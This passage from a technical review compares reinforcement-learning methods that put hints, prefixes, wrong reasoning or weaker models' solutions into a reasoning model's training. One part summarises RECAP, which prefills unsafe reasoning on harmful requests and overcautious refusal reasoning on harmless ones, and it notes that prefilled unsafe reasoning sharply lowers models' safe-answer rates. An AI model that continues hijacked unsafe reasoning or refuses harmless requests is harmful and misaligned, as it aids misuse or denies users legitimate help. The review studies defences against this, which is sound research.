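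*Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (Nath, Lau and colleagues, 2025) introduced Guide, which adds a hint to the prompt only after every rollout in a group has failed, as LoPE does with its pseudo-Latin. GPT-4o wrote the hints from reference solutions. The update removes the hint from the prompt and applies an importance-sampling correction. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average pass@1 over seven benchmarks was 51.0 percent with Guide and 49.3 with GRPO, and pass@16 was 70.2 percent with Guide and 67.1 with GRPO.

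Giving hints on every problem lowered average pass@1 to 41.0 percent, not far above the untrained model's 38.4. Deng put a draft in every prompt, which did similar harm only when the draft contained the right answer to the problem being asked. An irrelevant draft probably does less harm because the learner can't come to depend on it.

Nath and colleagues found that training diverged after about 50 steps when they combined the correction with GRPO's usual clipping, so they removed the clipping.

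Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, point out that ignoring the prefix's tokens in the update, as PrefixRL does, doesn't solve the mismatch, because the learner's own tokens still depend on the prefix. Their method, OC-GRPO, uses the same kind of correction as Guide, multiplying each token's contribution by the token's probability on the bare problem divided by its probability with the help.

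Agrawal and colleagues prove that applying the ratio to whole answers multiplies, on average, the credit for a success by p/q and the penalty for a failure by (1−p)/(1−q), where p is the learner's probability of success on the bare problem and q is its probability with help. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.5, a success keeps only 2 percent of its credit, while the penalty for a failure almost doubles. They see this as rewarding real problem-solving over following hints.

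It also takes back most of what the help provided. Let S be the average direction that makes the bare-problem learner's right answers more likely, and F the same for its wrong answers. The corrected update is

p(1 − q)S − (1 − p)qF

The probabilities of all answers must add up to 1, so pS + (1 − p)F = 0. Substituting this leaves pS, which doesn't depend on q and is exactly the average update of ordinary RL on the bare problem. The help makes successes more frequent, but each counts for proportionally less, so the learner gets a steadier signal with the same average. OC-GRPO corrects token by token and clips the result, so it doesn't follow this calculation exactly, and some of its benefit may come from the difference.

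With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, OC-GRPO beat GRPO by an average of 3.9 points. It also helped with models of 3 and 1.5 billion parameters, while methods without the correction did worse than GRPO. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that back-generalization depends on a model's capacity. Size can't be the only factor, because AdaPrefix-GRPO, which uses no such correction, gained 22 points over GRPO on held-out problems with a 0.6-billion-parameter model. However, AdaPrefix-GRPO shortens its prefixes to nothing by the end of training.

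| Method | Extra text in the prompt | How often | Preparation for its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrefixRL | Opening of a correct solution | 3 of every 4 prompts | Also trains on bare problems |
| POPE | Short opening of a human solution | Half of the prompts for hard problems | Also trains on bare problems |
| Guide | Written hint | After a whole group fails | Corrects the update |
| OC-GRPO | Opening or hint | Hard problems | Corrects the update |
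| AdaPrefix-GRPO | Opening of a correct solution | Most of training | Shortens the opening to nothing |
| Mismatched-wrong | Wrong solution to another problem | Every prompt | None |

Deng could borrow from any of these. The simplest change would be to replace the drafts with "N/A" for the last fifth of training, when AdaPrefix-GRPO withdraws its prefixes. In a single run without that final phase, AdaPrefix-GRPO scored 44.8 percent on held-out problems instead of 48.2. The difference is barely larger than the uncertainty from the choice of test problems, but it is about three times Deng's gain on MATH-500. If keeping the drafts until the end of training similarly lowers the mismatched-wrong learner's test score, that score may understate how much the drafts help.

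## Wrong reasoning about the same problem

PrefixRL's correct openings made hard problems easier, but several groups have deliberately trained models on wrong openings, which make problems harder, and rewarded the models for reaching a good answer anyway. These experiments resemble Deng's matched-wrong run, in which every prompt held a wrong solution to the problem being asked and the learner finished slightly behind no-draft GRPO.

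The four reinforcement-learning experiments below all use a prefill, which is text placed at the start of the model's answer as if the model had written it. If the problem is to count the divisors of 72, a prefill might read "Since 72 = 2³ × 3², there are 3 × 2 choices of exponents". The model continues from there and earns the reward only if it corrects the mistake of leaving out exponents of zero and arrives at 12.

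Such training could make a model better at recovering once its reasoning has gone wrong, and could also improve its reasoning on ordinary problems, without planted errors. The evidence for recovery is stronger, but Deng tested only on ordinary problems, so only results on ordinary problems are relevant to Deng's scores.

### Recovering from a bad start

Reasoning models tend to follow whatever reasoning they are given. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* with five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On MATH-500, the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 89.8 to 82.8 percent when it had to continue reasoning begun by the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The small model's accuracy rose from 77.8 to 91.2 percent when it continued the large model's reasoning. On harmful requests, continuing the small model's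 reasoning cut the other four models' rate of safe answers by an average of 36 percent.

Their method, RECAP, first appeared in October 2025 and trains models to abandon a bad line of reasoning. It plants two kinds:

- **Harmful requests:** A 7-billion-parameter model with weak safety training writes five lines of reasoning, and a safety classifier helps pick one that goes along with the request.
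- **Harmless requests that sound dangerous**, such as how to kill a Python process: An overcautious model writes reasoning that leads toward a refusal.

The first 500 words become the opening of the learner's reasoning on half of the safety prompts. The remaining safety prompts and the 3,000 mathematics prompts in the same training set get no such opening. The update uses only the tokens that the learner writes after the opening, and the reward depends on the learner's final response.

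The baseline is DAPO, the GRPO variant described earlier, on the same prompts without the openings. These are the scores for an 8-billion-parameter learner:

| Percent | DAPO | RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to harmful requests | 96.8 | 99.7 |
| The same requests, with unsafe reasoning already begun | 79.2 | 98.7 |
| Safe answers to disguised harmful requests, two benchmarks | 72.9, 68.9 | 88.8, 86.8 |
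| Helpful answers to harmless requests, two benchmarks | 78.0, 82.8 | 91.9, 91.8 |

The second row measures recovery directly and shows a very large gain. A 14-billion-parameter learner improved almost as much, from 80.5 to 98.1 percent. The unsafe reasoning in this test came from a different model than the one used in training, so the learner had not just memorized one model's style. It also stayed safe when an attacker repeatedly forced its reasoning to start over. Averaged over both learners, the headline relative improvements are 12.3 percent on harmful requests (10.0 percentage points), 21.0 percent on disguised ones (15.1 points) and 7.8 percent in helpfulness (6.4 points).

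The tests with disguised requests fall between tests of recovery and tests of ordinary reasoning. They contain no planted reasoning, but the request itself leads the model to reason wrongly at first, so the model still has to notice its own mistake. On one of the two benchmarks, the model trained with RECAP reconsidered its reasoning in 74.2 percent of its answers, compared with 43.9 percent for the model trained with DAPO.

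Whether the planted reasoning was right or wrong mattered much more than which model wrote it. When Peng and colleagues trained a Qwen learner on openings from a small Llama model instead of a Qwen-based one, the scores hardly changed. When they planted safe reasoning on harmful requests, the learner did much worse than with plain DAPO, presumably because it could earn the reward by continuing the reasoning it was given. Deng's learner collapsed in a similar way when its prompt contained the right answer.

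Mathematics is a harder case because a solution can go wrong in many ways and it is unclear which errors are worth practicing on. In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) tried the same idea on math problems. For each problem, GPT-4o-mini wrote a single step containing one error, either in calculation, such as a lost minus sign, or in reasoning, such as a misapplied rule. This step became the start of the learner's answer, and the learner was instructed to correct any errors it noticed. The learner was Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO on 500 MATH problems, with a reward of 1 for a right final answer and −1 for a wrong one. The planted step is part of the prompt, so the update should act only on what follows it.

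| Problems solved out of 100 | No planted error | Planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 31 | 20 |
| GRPO without planted errors | 41 | 19 |
| GRPO with calculation errors | 37 | 21 |
| GRPO with reasoning errors | 38 | 23 |
| GRPO with both kinds | 41 | 24 |

The five-problem lead in the last column, 24 against 19, may be due to chance. The standard error of a score of 24 percent on 100 problems is √(0.24 × 0.76/100), or about 4.3 points, and that of the difference between two such scores is about 5.8. A paired comparison could be more precise, since both models faced the same problems. But even if the learner trained on both kinds of error solved every problem the other did and five more, a split that uneven would have a 6 percent probability by chance. Amjith and colleagues write that the overlapping error bars prevent strong conclusions. The tie at 41 is also uncertain, since a true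 difference of several points could easily go undetected.

The training was also light, with 150 steps and two rollouts per prompt. A pair of rollouts gives GRPO a signal only if it contains one right and one wrong answer, which is true of only 36 percent of pairs at a success rate of 24 percent. The experiment is too small to show whether RECAP's gains in recovery carry over to mathematics.

### Teaching corrections by example

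In these experiments the learner has to find its own way back from the error. A cheaper approach is to write the correction out and train the model to reproduce it. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tested this with three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku. In a fifth of the worked solutions, they replaced between one and four correct steps with a sequence like this one, from 1234 × 5678:

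1. Add 9872 + 86380 to get 106252.
2. Ah! I made a mistake.
3. Add 9872 + 86380 to get 96252.

The loss skips the wrong step, so the model does not learn to write it. The admission and the correction are training targets.

Compared with the same models trained only on clean solutions, these models gained less than 5 points on multiplication. On Sudoku, two of the three gained about 10 points and the third gained nothing. The models had learned to correct planted errors but were much worse with real ones, which Wu and colleagues took from the models trained on clean solutions:

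| Percent of errors | Planted | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen on Sudoku, noticed | 94 | 8 |
| Gemma on multiplication, noticed | 83 | 20 |
| Qwen on multiplication, noticed | 100 | 78 |
| Qwen on multiplication, corrected | 99 | 40 |

In a quarter of the cases where Qwen failed to correct a real multiplication error, it simply repeated the wrong step.

Wu and colleagues blame distribution shift, meaning a difference between the training examples and what the model meets in use. The planted errors were similar in kind to real ones. In 10,000 random draws, the error generator exactly reproduced more than 95 percent of a sample of real multiplication errors. But the generator puts errors at random steps, usually ones the model would have got right, so they stand out. Real errors occur where the model's own calculation gives the wrong result, and repeating the calculation is likely to give the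 same result.

They suggest that this helps explain why reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own mistakes, has been better at producing self-correction. Their experiment supports only half of that argument, because they did not run reinforcement learning on the same tasks. RECAP shows that reinforcement learning can teach recovery even when another model wrote the bad reasoning. But its task was to notice unsafe reasoning, which may be easier than finding a slip in one's own arithmetic.

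### Gains on ordinary problems

The largest gain on ordinary problems came from using the learner's own mistakes. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) started from problems a model already solves almost every time. They had a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 write 128 solutions to each of the 7,500 MATH training problems. For 2,147 of the problems, 121 to 127 solutions were correct.

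Plain RLVR learns little from problems the learner almost always solves. If the learner solves a problem 124 times out of 128, all 16 rollouts in a group are right about 60 percent of the time, and such a group gives no training signal. So for each problem, the method cuts one of the rare wrong solutions at nine points, from 10 to 90 percent of the way through, and keeps the opening from which the learner still reaches the right answer closest to half the time. At a success rate of one-half, the 16 rollouts are almost never all right or all wrong, and Dr. GRPO gives the problem about eight times as much weight as it would without the wrong opening.

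The failed opening goes right after the marker that starts the model's thinking, and the update acts only on the continuation. Every training prompt had such an opening and no test prompt did. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Training problems | Percent solved |
|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 40.6 |
| All 7,500 MATH problems | 40.9 |
| The 2,147 nearly solved problems | 40.7 |
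| The same 2,147, with failed openings | 44.5 |
| 2,147 new problems that the learner solved about half the time | 44.0 |

Kim and colleagues report no repeated training runs, but they tried six rules for where to cut the failed solutions, and all six gave averages between 43.9 and 44.5 percent, so the result is unlikely to be due to a lucky run. Simply cutting every failed solution in half gave 44.3. After the scores stopped rising, they collected fresh failures from the improved learner and trained on those, which added another half point, a gain too small to be sure of.

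The last row of the table suggests that the method works because it gives the model problems of medium difficulty. Training on new problems of medium difficulty, with no planted errors, raised the average almost as much. With a longer limit on response length, it raised the average to 44.4, practically the same as the method did.

The two trained models nevertheless differed sharply in how well they recovered. Kim and colleagues gave each model the first 30 percent of one of its own solutions to 131 test problems, choosing either a wrong solution or a right one:

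| Percent solved | No opening | Wrong opening | Correct opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 50.3 | 38.3 | 70.3 |
| Trained on new medium problems | 53.1 | 36.2 | 72.2 |
| Trained with failed openings | 53.4 | 46.9 | 65.5 |

Training with wrong openings roughly halved the harm from a wrong opening. It also reduced the benefit of a correct one, so the trained model scored lower than the untrained model when the opening was correct. Training on medium problems gave the same ordinary accuracy without improving recovery from wrong openings, so the gain in ordinary accuracy does not require better recovery. The simplest explanation is that both models improved because their training problems were hard enough to teach them something, and adding a wrong opening is one way to make an easy problem hard.

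False information about a picture can serve the same purpose. *MIRA* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trains Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about images, many of them mathematical diagrams. The learner describes the image, and GPT-5.4 changes details in the description so that it points to a wrong answer. In one example, the altered description misstates how two resistors are connected. Another model tries to answer from the text alone, and an altered description stays in the training data only if the change turns that model's right answer into a wrong one. The false description becomes the start of the learner's answer, but the update doesn't train the learner to produce it. Training uses about one such prompt for every two ordinary ones.

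The method adds two aids. In half of the rollouts for a false description, a cue follows it, such as "Wait, I may have misinterpreted the image." A judge model also gives a small bonus to right answers that explicitly reject the false details. Yin and colleagues removed these parts in turn and averaged the scores on four mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Percent solved |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 50.2 |
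| GRPO | 55.6 |
| GRPO with false descriptions | 55.1 |
| The same, with cues in half the rollouts | 56.7 |
| The same, with cues and the bonus (full MIRA) | 57.2 |

The advertised gain of about 7 points is measured against the untrained model. Ordinary GRPO accounts for 5.5 of those points, and MIRA adds 1.6. MIRA's added gain is small but probably real. Training runs were not repeated, so a 1.6-point lead on one model would be doubtful by itself, but MIRA also led GRPO on three other Qwen vision models, by averages of 1.0 to 1.9 points. On those models, it scored higher in 11 of the 12 benchmark comparisons and tied in the other.

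The false descriptions did not help without the cues. Yin and colleagues suggest that the learner then answers directly without using the description, which still earns the reward. They also found that fewer groups had identical rewards under MIRA than under GRPO, because the false descriptions make easy problems harder, as the failed openings did.

The evidence on recovery is less clear. With a false description in place, accuracy rose from 19.5 percent before training to 50.7 percent after, but there is no GRPO score for comparison, and accuracy on ordinary prompts in the same test also rose, by 25 points. More reflection also led the trained model to "correct" things that were already right. On MathVerse, one of the four benchmarks, it did this on 42 of 3,940 problems, compared with 12 for GRPO.

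RECAP's mathematics scores suggest that this kind of safety training at least does not harm mathematical performance. Over three runs, the 8-billion-parameter learner averaged 84.3 percent on MATH-500 with RECAP and 83.1 with DAPO. This lead is about as large as Deng's lead over GRPO without drafts, yet RECAP's mathematics prompts contained no wrong text. On AIME 2024, with 16 tries per problem, the learner scored 72.2 percent with RECAP and 64.5 with DAPO, but it scored 71.1 before training. For the 14-billion-parameter learner, the differences were all below one point. Peng and colleagues do not claim that the planted reasoning caused any of these gains.

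### Why Deng's matched-wrong run did not gain

The matched-wrong run looks less like an exception once the results on ordinary problems stand side by side:

| | Wrong text | Share of training prompts | Training problems | Change from plain RL, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Opening of the learner's own failed solution | All | Nearly always solved | +3.8 |
| Yin and colleagues, full method | False image description, with cues and a bonus | A third | Mixed | +1.6 |
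| Yin and colleagues, description only | False image description | A third | Mixed | −0.5 |
| Amjith and colleagues | One wrong step | Not given | Mixed | 0 |
| Deng, matched-wrong | Complete wrong solution | All | MATH levels 3 to 5 | −0.5 |

In the last three rows, the wrong text is about the question being asked, the problems vary in difficulty, and the model gets no special help or reward for correcting the error. None of the three shows a gain. It is therefore more useful to ask what the two successful methods did differently than why Deng's run failed.

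**Prefill or quoted draft.** A learner has to continue a prefill as its own reasoning, while Deng's prompt quotes the draft under a heading and warns that it may contain errors. The quoting and the warning might make the draft easier to skip. Yin and colleagues compared a prefill with a quoted draft that carried a similar warning, and the prefill scored 53.5 percent over five benchmarks against 52.3 for the quoted draft. But only the prefill version had cues. Without them, the prefill averages 55.1 percent on the four mathematics benchmarks and the quoted version 55.5, so the advantage seems to come from the cues. This is one comparison between single training runs, but it gives no reason to think that moving Deng's drafts into the answer would be enough.

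**A share of prompts or all of them.** RECAP worked best when only some prompts had a bad opening. In an experiment with safety prompts alone, the rate of safe answers on one benchmark of disguised requests changed as follows:

| Harmful prompts with unsafe openings | None | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, percent | 69.2 | 67.2 | 79.3 | 85.8 | 80.4 |

Peng and colleagues attribute the drop at the end to the model never practicing starting safe reasoning by itself. Even so, using the openings on every harmful prompt beat using none by 11 points. MIRA did best with false descriptions on half of the prompts, and its lead over GRPO almost disappeared at 70 percent. Kim and colleagues put a failed opening in every prompt and had the largest gain of all. Their average fell from 44.5 to 42.3 percent when they mixed in, without openings, the MATH problems that the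 learner solved less often. Deng might do better with drafts in only some of the prompts, as Shen and colleagues did with their weak-model prefixes, but a draft in every prompt could still help.

**Which problems get the wrong text.** This difference fits the results best. As with Shen's weak-model prefixes, wrong text can make easy problems more informative and hard ones less so. Suppose, for illustration, that a wrong draft halves the learner's success rate p. Dr. GRPO's weight for the problem, p(1 − p), then changes as follows:

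| Success rate without the draft | With the draft | Weight without | Weight with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 48.5% | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.16 | 0.09 |

Kim and colleagues used only nearly solved problems, whereas Deng left out the two easiest levels of MATH, and the untrained learner was far from mastering the rest. Most of Deng's training problems were probably hard enough already, so a misleading draft would have pushed many of them past the most useful difficulty. This would happen to fewer problems as the learner improved. Nobody has measured how much the drafts lowered the learner's success rate.

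The length of the wrong reasoning may also matter, since only Deng showed the learner complete solutions. RECAP did better with 500-word openings than with 700-word ones. A direct test would use matched wrong drafts only on problems that the learner solves at least 15 times out of 16, and would cut each draft in half.

The matched-wrong learner may also have become better at recovering from a wrong draft, which Deng's tests without drafts could not detect. Running the released models on MATH-500 with a wrong draft in each prompt would check this without new training.

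The same explanation might apply to Deng's main method. A draft about another problem gives the learner no error to fix, but it could still distract the learner, making easy problems harder and producing more groups with both right and wrong answers. Correct drafts for other problems gave poor results, which counts against this explanation unless correct drafts distract less than wrong ones. The share of mixed groups in each run would show whether they do, but Deng does not report it.

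## Training directly on another model's solutions

Deng keeps the drafts in the prompt, so training never makes the learner more likely to write them. Other methods use a second model's output in the loss, either as text for the learner to copy or as a score on the learner's own text. Two sets of experiments trained models to copy solutions that were wrong or written for other problems, and their results differ sharply from what Deng found with such solutions in the prompt.

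### A weaker model's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether a weak model can usefully supervise a strong one. They worked at OpenAI, and the weak model stood in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The experiment had four steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels for a task.
2. Use it to label new examples, mistakes included.
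3. Fine-tune a large model on those labels.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, as a ceiling.

They then calculated how much of the gap between the small model and the ceiling the weak labels had recovered:

gap recovered = (large model with weak labels − small model) / (ceiling − small model)

If the small model scores 60 percent, the large model 70 and the ceiling 80, the large model has recovered half the gap. GPT-4 typically recovered about that share on language tasks when it was trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. Adding a loss term that encouraged confident predictions raised the share recovered to nearly 80 percent. Results were much poorer on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, and no method worked in every setting.

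Burns and colleagues suggest that a large model already represents such tasks well, so the labels only have to bring out abilities the model already has. But their language tasks only required choosing between two labels. A worked solution has hundreds of tokens, so the model has far more to copy, including the errors.

### A weaker model's solutions

*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested a method called W2SR (weak-to-strong reasoning), which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with a weaker model's whole solutions as targets.

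The teachers were Qwen2.5 models that had already gone through GRPO. Each wrote one solution to every MATH problem at levels 3 to 5, the levels that Deng used. A larger Qwen2.5 model then trained on all the solutions, only the correct ones or only the wrong ones:

| Average over five benchmarks, percent | 7B math learner, 1.5B teacher | 14B learner, 7B teacher | 32B learner, 14B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
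| Teacher | 30.86 | 50.47 | 54.71 |
| Untrained learner | 30.71 | 35.91 | 38.92 |
| Wrong solutions only | 43.77 | 50.28 | 55.94 |
| All solutions | 45.57 | 50.02 | 58.73 |
| Correct solutions only | 50.76 | 53.18 | 59.83 |
| GRPO on the learner itself | 49.32 | 54.71 | 59.57 |

Copying a teacher's correct solutions worked about as well as running GRPO on the learner, and for the smallest learner it cut training time by a factor of 25. That figure slightly overstates the saving, because the teacher needed its own GRPO run first. Yuan and colleagues used teachers that another group had already trained.

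The best-known claim, that W2SR recovers 94 percent of RL's gain, comes from one learner on MATH-500, with correct solutions only. The measure is the one Burns and colleagues used, with the GRPO-trained learner as the ceiling:

(79.0 − 59.0) / (80.2 − 59.0) = 0.94

The ratio becomes erratic when the teacher scores close to the ceiling. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* reports a recovery of 200 percent on MATH-500 for the 32-billion-parameter learner, which beat GRPO by only 1.6 points.

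Training on wrong solutions alone also raised every learner far above its untrained score. Yuan and colleagues conclude that correctness is not essential, and write that wrong solutions alone beat the unfiltered set for the smallest learner. However, their averages for that learner are 43.77 with wrong solutions and 45.57 with the unfiltered set. The unfiltered set is the correct set plus the wrong solutions, and adding the wrong solutions lowered the learners' averages by 5.2, 3.2 and 1.1 points.

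Some of what the model learned from these solutions was probably how to present an answer. GPQA, one of the five benchmarks, has science questions with four options, so blind guessing scores 25 percent. The 7-billion-parameter learner scored 14.14 percent before training, which suggests that it often gave no usable answer. Training on wrong solutions raised its score to 35.86 percent, slightly more than training on correct ones did (33.33 percent). On the competition problems of AMC 2023, the model scored 62.5 percent after training on correct solutions and 42.5 percent after training on wrong ones. That gap is eight problems out of 40, with one attempt at each, and it accounts for more than half of the difference between the two averages.

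The teacher's earlier RL mattered more than its size. A 1.5-billion-parameter teacher trained with RL brought the 7-billion-parameter learner to 71.2 percent on MATH-500, while a 32-billion-parameter teacher trained without RL brought it to 67.2 percent.

### Solutions attached to the wrong problems

In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied reinforcement learning after this kind of fine-tuning. They used puzzles such as Countdown, where the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and Arc-1D, where the player infers a rule that changes one row of cells into another.

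They first tested wrong solutions that were paired with the puzzles they attempted. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model by RL and collected its right and wrong solutions to new puzzles. They then fine-tuned fresh copies of the original model on either the right or the wrong solutions, and ran RL on those copies. Training on wrong solutions moved the final score in the same direction as training on right ones on all but one of the tasks where they could compare the two. With a 7-billion-parameter model on Countdown, the two versions finished at 37.5 and 40.5 percent.

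Then they took solutions that had worked well as preparation for RL and shuffled them, so that each puzzle was paired with the intact solution to a different puzzle. With the unshuffled data, the 3-billion-parameter model had reached 69.7 percent on Countdown and 90.1 percent on Arc-1D. After fine-tuning on the shuffled data, RL recovered a negligible reward in its first 60 to 80 updates and then stalled. In one printed answer to a Countdown puzzle, the model calculates 951 − 48 as 885, writes that it has made a mistake, tries again, writes that it has succeeded, and then gives an expression that doesn't match its steps.

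The fine-tuning loss explains why shuffling does so much damage. In shuffled data, the solution y has nothing to do with the problem x. Apart from memorizing the training pairs, the best a model can do is to give every solution its overall frequency in the data, whatever the problem:

π(y | x) = p(y) for every x

Fine-tuning therefore trains the model to ignore the problem. Cai and colleagues attribute the failure to memorized pairs, which they say RL cannot undo. Under both explanations, the model's answer to a new puzzle stops depending on the puzzle. Suppose a model that uses the problem succeeds once in 20 tries. Then 56 percent of groups of 16 rollouts contain at least one success. If ignoring the problem cuts the success rate to one in 10,000, only 0.16 percent of groups do, and RL has almost nothing to reinforce.

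In fine-tuning, shuffling makes the problem irrelevant. Deng's method instead puts the shuffled draft in the prompt, and the checker still rewards only the answer to x, so the model does best by reading the problem and ignoring the draft.

A wrong solution to the right puzzle still uses that puzzle's numbers, and often a sensible method up to the mistake, so RL starts from a model whose output still depends on the prompt. The shuffled solutions had the same layout and failed, which also counts against a suggestion by Cai and colleagues that the layout of a solution is enough to prepare a model for RL.

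The two uses of text rank the four kinds of solution very differently:

| Solution | In the prompt during RL (Deng) | As a fine-tuning target |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, same problem | Collapse | Best results in W2SR |
| Wrong, same problem | About level with no draft | Better than no training; RL still works afterward |
| Correct, other problem | Slightly worse than no draft | RL fails afterward |
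| Wrong, other problem | Slightly better than no draft | Untested |

Cai and colleagues' shuffled solutions were correct for their original puzzles, so they belong in the third row. The last cell is empty, but the argument about the loss doesn't depend on whether the solutions are correct, so training on wrong ones should fail in the same way.

### Mixing a stronger model's solutions into the group

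Supervised fine-tuning doesn't check what the model copies. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced LUFFY, which makes the strength of the copying depend on reward. Each group has seven of the learner's own rollouts and one solution by DeepSeek-R1. A checker scores all eight, and the advantage of each is its reward minus the group's mean reward.

If all seven rollouts fail, the mean reward is 1/8, so DeepSeek-R1's solution gets an advantage of +0.875 and each failed rollout gets −0.125. Ordinary GRPO would provide no learning signal in this case. If all seven succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from DeepSeek-R1's solution.

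The objective adds up two kinds of term:

J = (1/Z) × [ Σ f(r̂) × A over DeepSeek-R1's tokens + Σ clip(r × A) over the learner's tokens ]

Here Z is the total number of tokens, A is the advantage, and r is GRPO's usual ratio between the learner's current and earlier probabilities. The ratio r̂ should divide the learner's probability for a token by the teacher's. Yan and colleagues set the teacher's probability to 1, so r̂ = π, the learner's own probability. This way they don't have to calculate the teacher's probability, and they avoid problems when the two models split text into tokens differently.

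Used without f, this ratio gives an unfamiliar token almost no weight. A token to which the learner gives a probability of 1 percent counts a hundredth as much as in supervised fine-tuning, although such tokens are where the learner has most to learn. In tests, the learner reinforced the parts of DeepSeek-R1's solutions that it already found likely, its entropy collapsed, and an early lead over ordinary RL disappeared. The shaping function corrects for this:

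f(π) = π / (π + 0.1)

Differentiating f gives the weight on each token's ∇ log π, before multiplying by the advantage:

| Learner's probability for the token | Fine-tuning | LUFFY without shaping | LUFFY with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

Shaping moves the emphasis to tokens that the learner considers possible but unlikely. The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B were:

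| Training | Six mathematics benchmarks, percent | Three general benchmarks, percent | Hours on 8 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 15.4 | – |
| Ordinary RL | 45.5 | 57.3 | Not given |
| Fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 44.1 | 47.5 | 24 |
| The same fine-tuning, then RL | 48.2 | 44.8 | 130 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 | 77 |

LUFFY's advertised gains of 6.4 points in mathematics and 6.2 elsewhere are over the best earlier published models. Its gains over ordinary RL on the same problems, which is the fairer comparison, are 4.6 and 0.5 points. LUFFY's clearest advantage is on problems that are too hard for the learner. When Yan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on a hard set, the reward fell to zero under ordinary RL but rose steadily under LUFFY. However, Setlur and colleagues got better results on hard problems with PrefixRL, which uses correct solutions without training the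 model to copy them, than with LUFFY, even after trying three settings of LUFFY's shaping function.

A wrong solution or a solution to another problem could not replace DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The checker would give it a reward of zero. It would then contribute nothing if the learner's rollouts all failed too, and if some succeeded, training would make the learner less likely to produce it. Yan and colleagues removed wrong solutions from their data before training.

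### Transferring only what RL changed

A weak model's solutions carry its limitations as well as anything useful. The W2SR results suggest that the useful part comes largely from the teacher's RL training. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, July 2026) introduced direct on-policy distillation (Direct-OPD), which tries to isolate that part.

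In ordinary on-policy distillation, the learner writes its own solutions, and training moves its probabilities at each token toward the teacher's at the same point. When the teacher is worse than the learner, this makes the learner worse. A 7-billion-parameter learner fell from 56.7 percent to about 50 percent on AIME 2024 after being trained to match a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher that scored 51.3 percent.

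Direct-OPD uses two versions of the teacher, from before and after its RL training, and takes the difference:

Δ(y | x) = log π_after(y | x) − log π_before(y | x)

Training raises the average Δ of the learner's own solutions, minus a penalty, α × KL, for moving away from the starting learner. The ideal result is

π_new(y | x) ∝ π_start(y | x) × (π_after(y | x) / π_before(y | x))^(1/α)

Suppose the next word in a solution to the divisor problem can be "factor" or "list", and α is 1:

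| | "factor" | "list" |
|---|---|---|
| Small model before RL | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Small model after RL | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Ratio | 2 | 0.75 |
| Learner at the start | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Learner after Direct-OPD | 0.86 | 0.14 |

Direct-OPD raises the learner's chance of choosing "factor" above 0.70, because RL made the small model more likely to choose it. Copying the small model's final probabilities would have lowered the learner's chance to 0.40.

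The difference Δ can also be used as a reward. If RL with a KL penalty reaches its optimum, the log-ratio between the trained and untrained models equals the reward, up to a scale and a constant for each problem. Real training stops short of that optimum, so Δ at best approximates the reward.

The transfer improved every learner, including two that started above the trained teacher:

| Percent on AIME 2024 / AIME 2025 | Before | After |
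|---|---|---|
| Small model (1.5B), from its own RL | 28.5 / 24.0 | 51.3 / 37.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 / 36.8 | 58.3 / 43.2 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7 / 40.5 | 63.1 / 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5 / 65.6 | 77.6 / 68.8 |

This is stronger evidence of weak-to-strong learning than most, because the last two learners were more accurate than their teacher as well as larger. The transfer takes about four hours on eight A100 GPUs, but the small model must have had its RL first. In Feng and colleagues' comparison, 1,500 steps of RL took 160 hours on 32 GPUs for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 320 hours for a 7-billion-parameter one, so running RL on the small model and then transferring takes about half the GPU time of running RL on the large model directly. It also gave better accuracy for the same number of RL steps.

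The signal is unreliable on text to which both versions of the small model assign low probability, since a ratio of two tiny probabilities can be large without meaning much. Feng and colleagues therefore trained on responses of only 2,000 tokens. Responses of 6,000 tokens moved one learner further toward the trained teacher but gave lower accuracy, 45.6 percent instead of 48.8. The best strength for the KL penalty also varied between pairs of models.

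### Using the change as a direction

Direct-OPD has no checker during the transfer, so the learner can gain only from changes that RL produced in the small model. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (Park, Bae and colleagues, 2026) keeps the checker and uses the small model's change to adjust the learner's ordinary RL update.

Let g be that update at one position, a list of how far to raise or lower the score of each possible next token. Let d be the direction of the teacher's change at the same position, scaled to length 1. On-policy reverse distillation (OPRD) replaces g with

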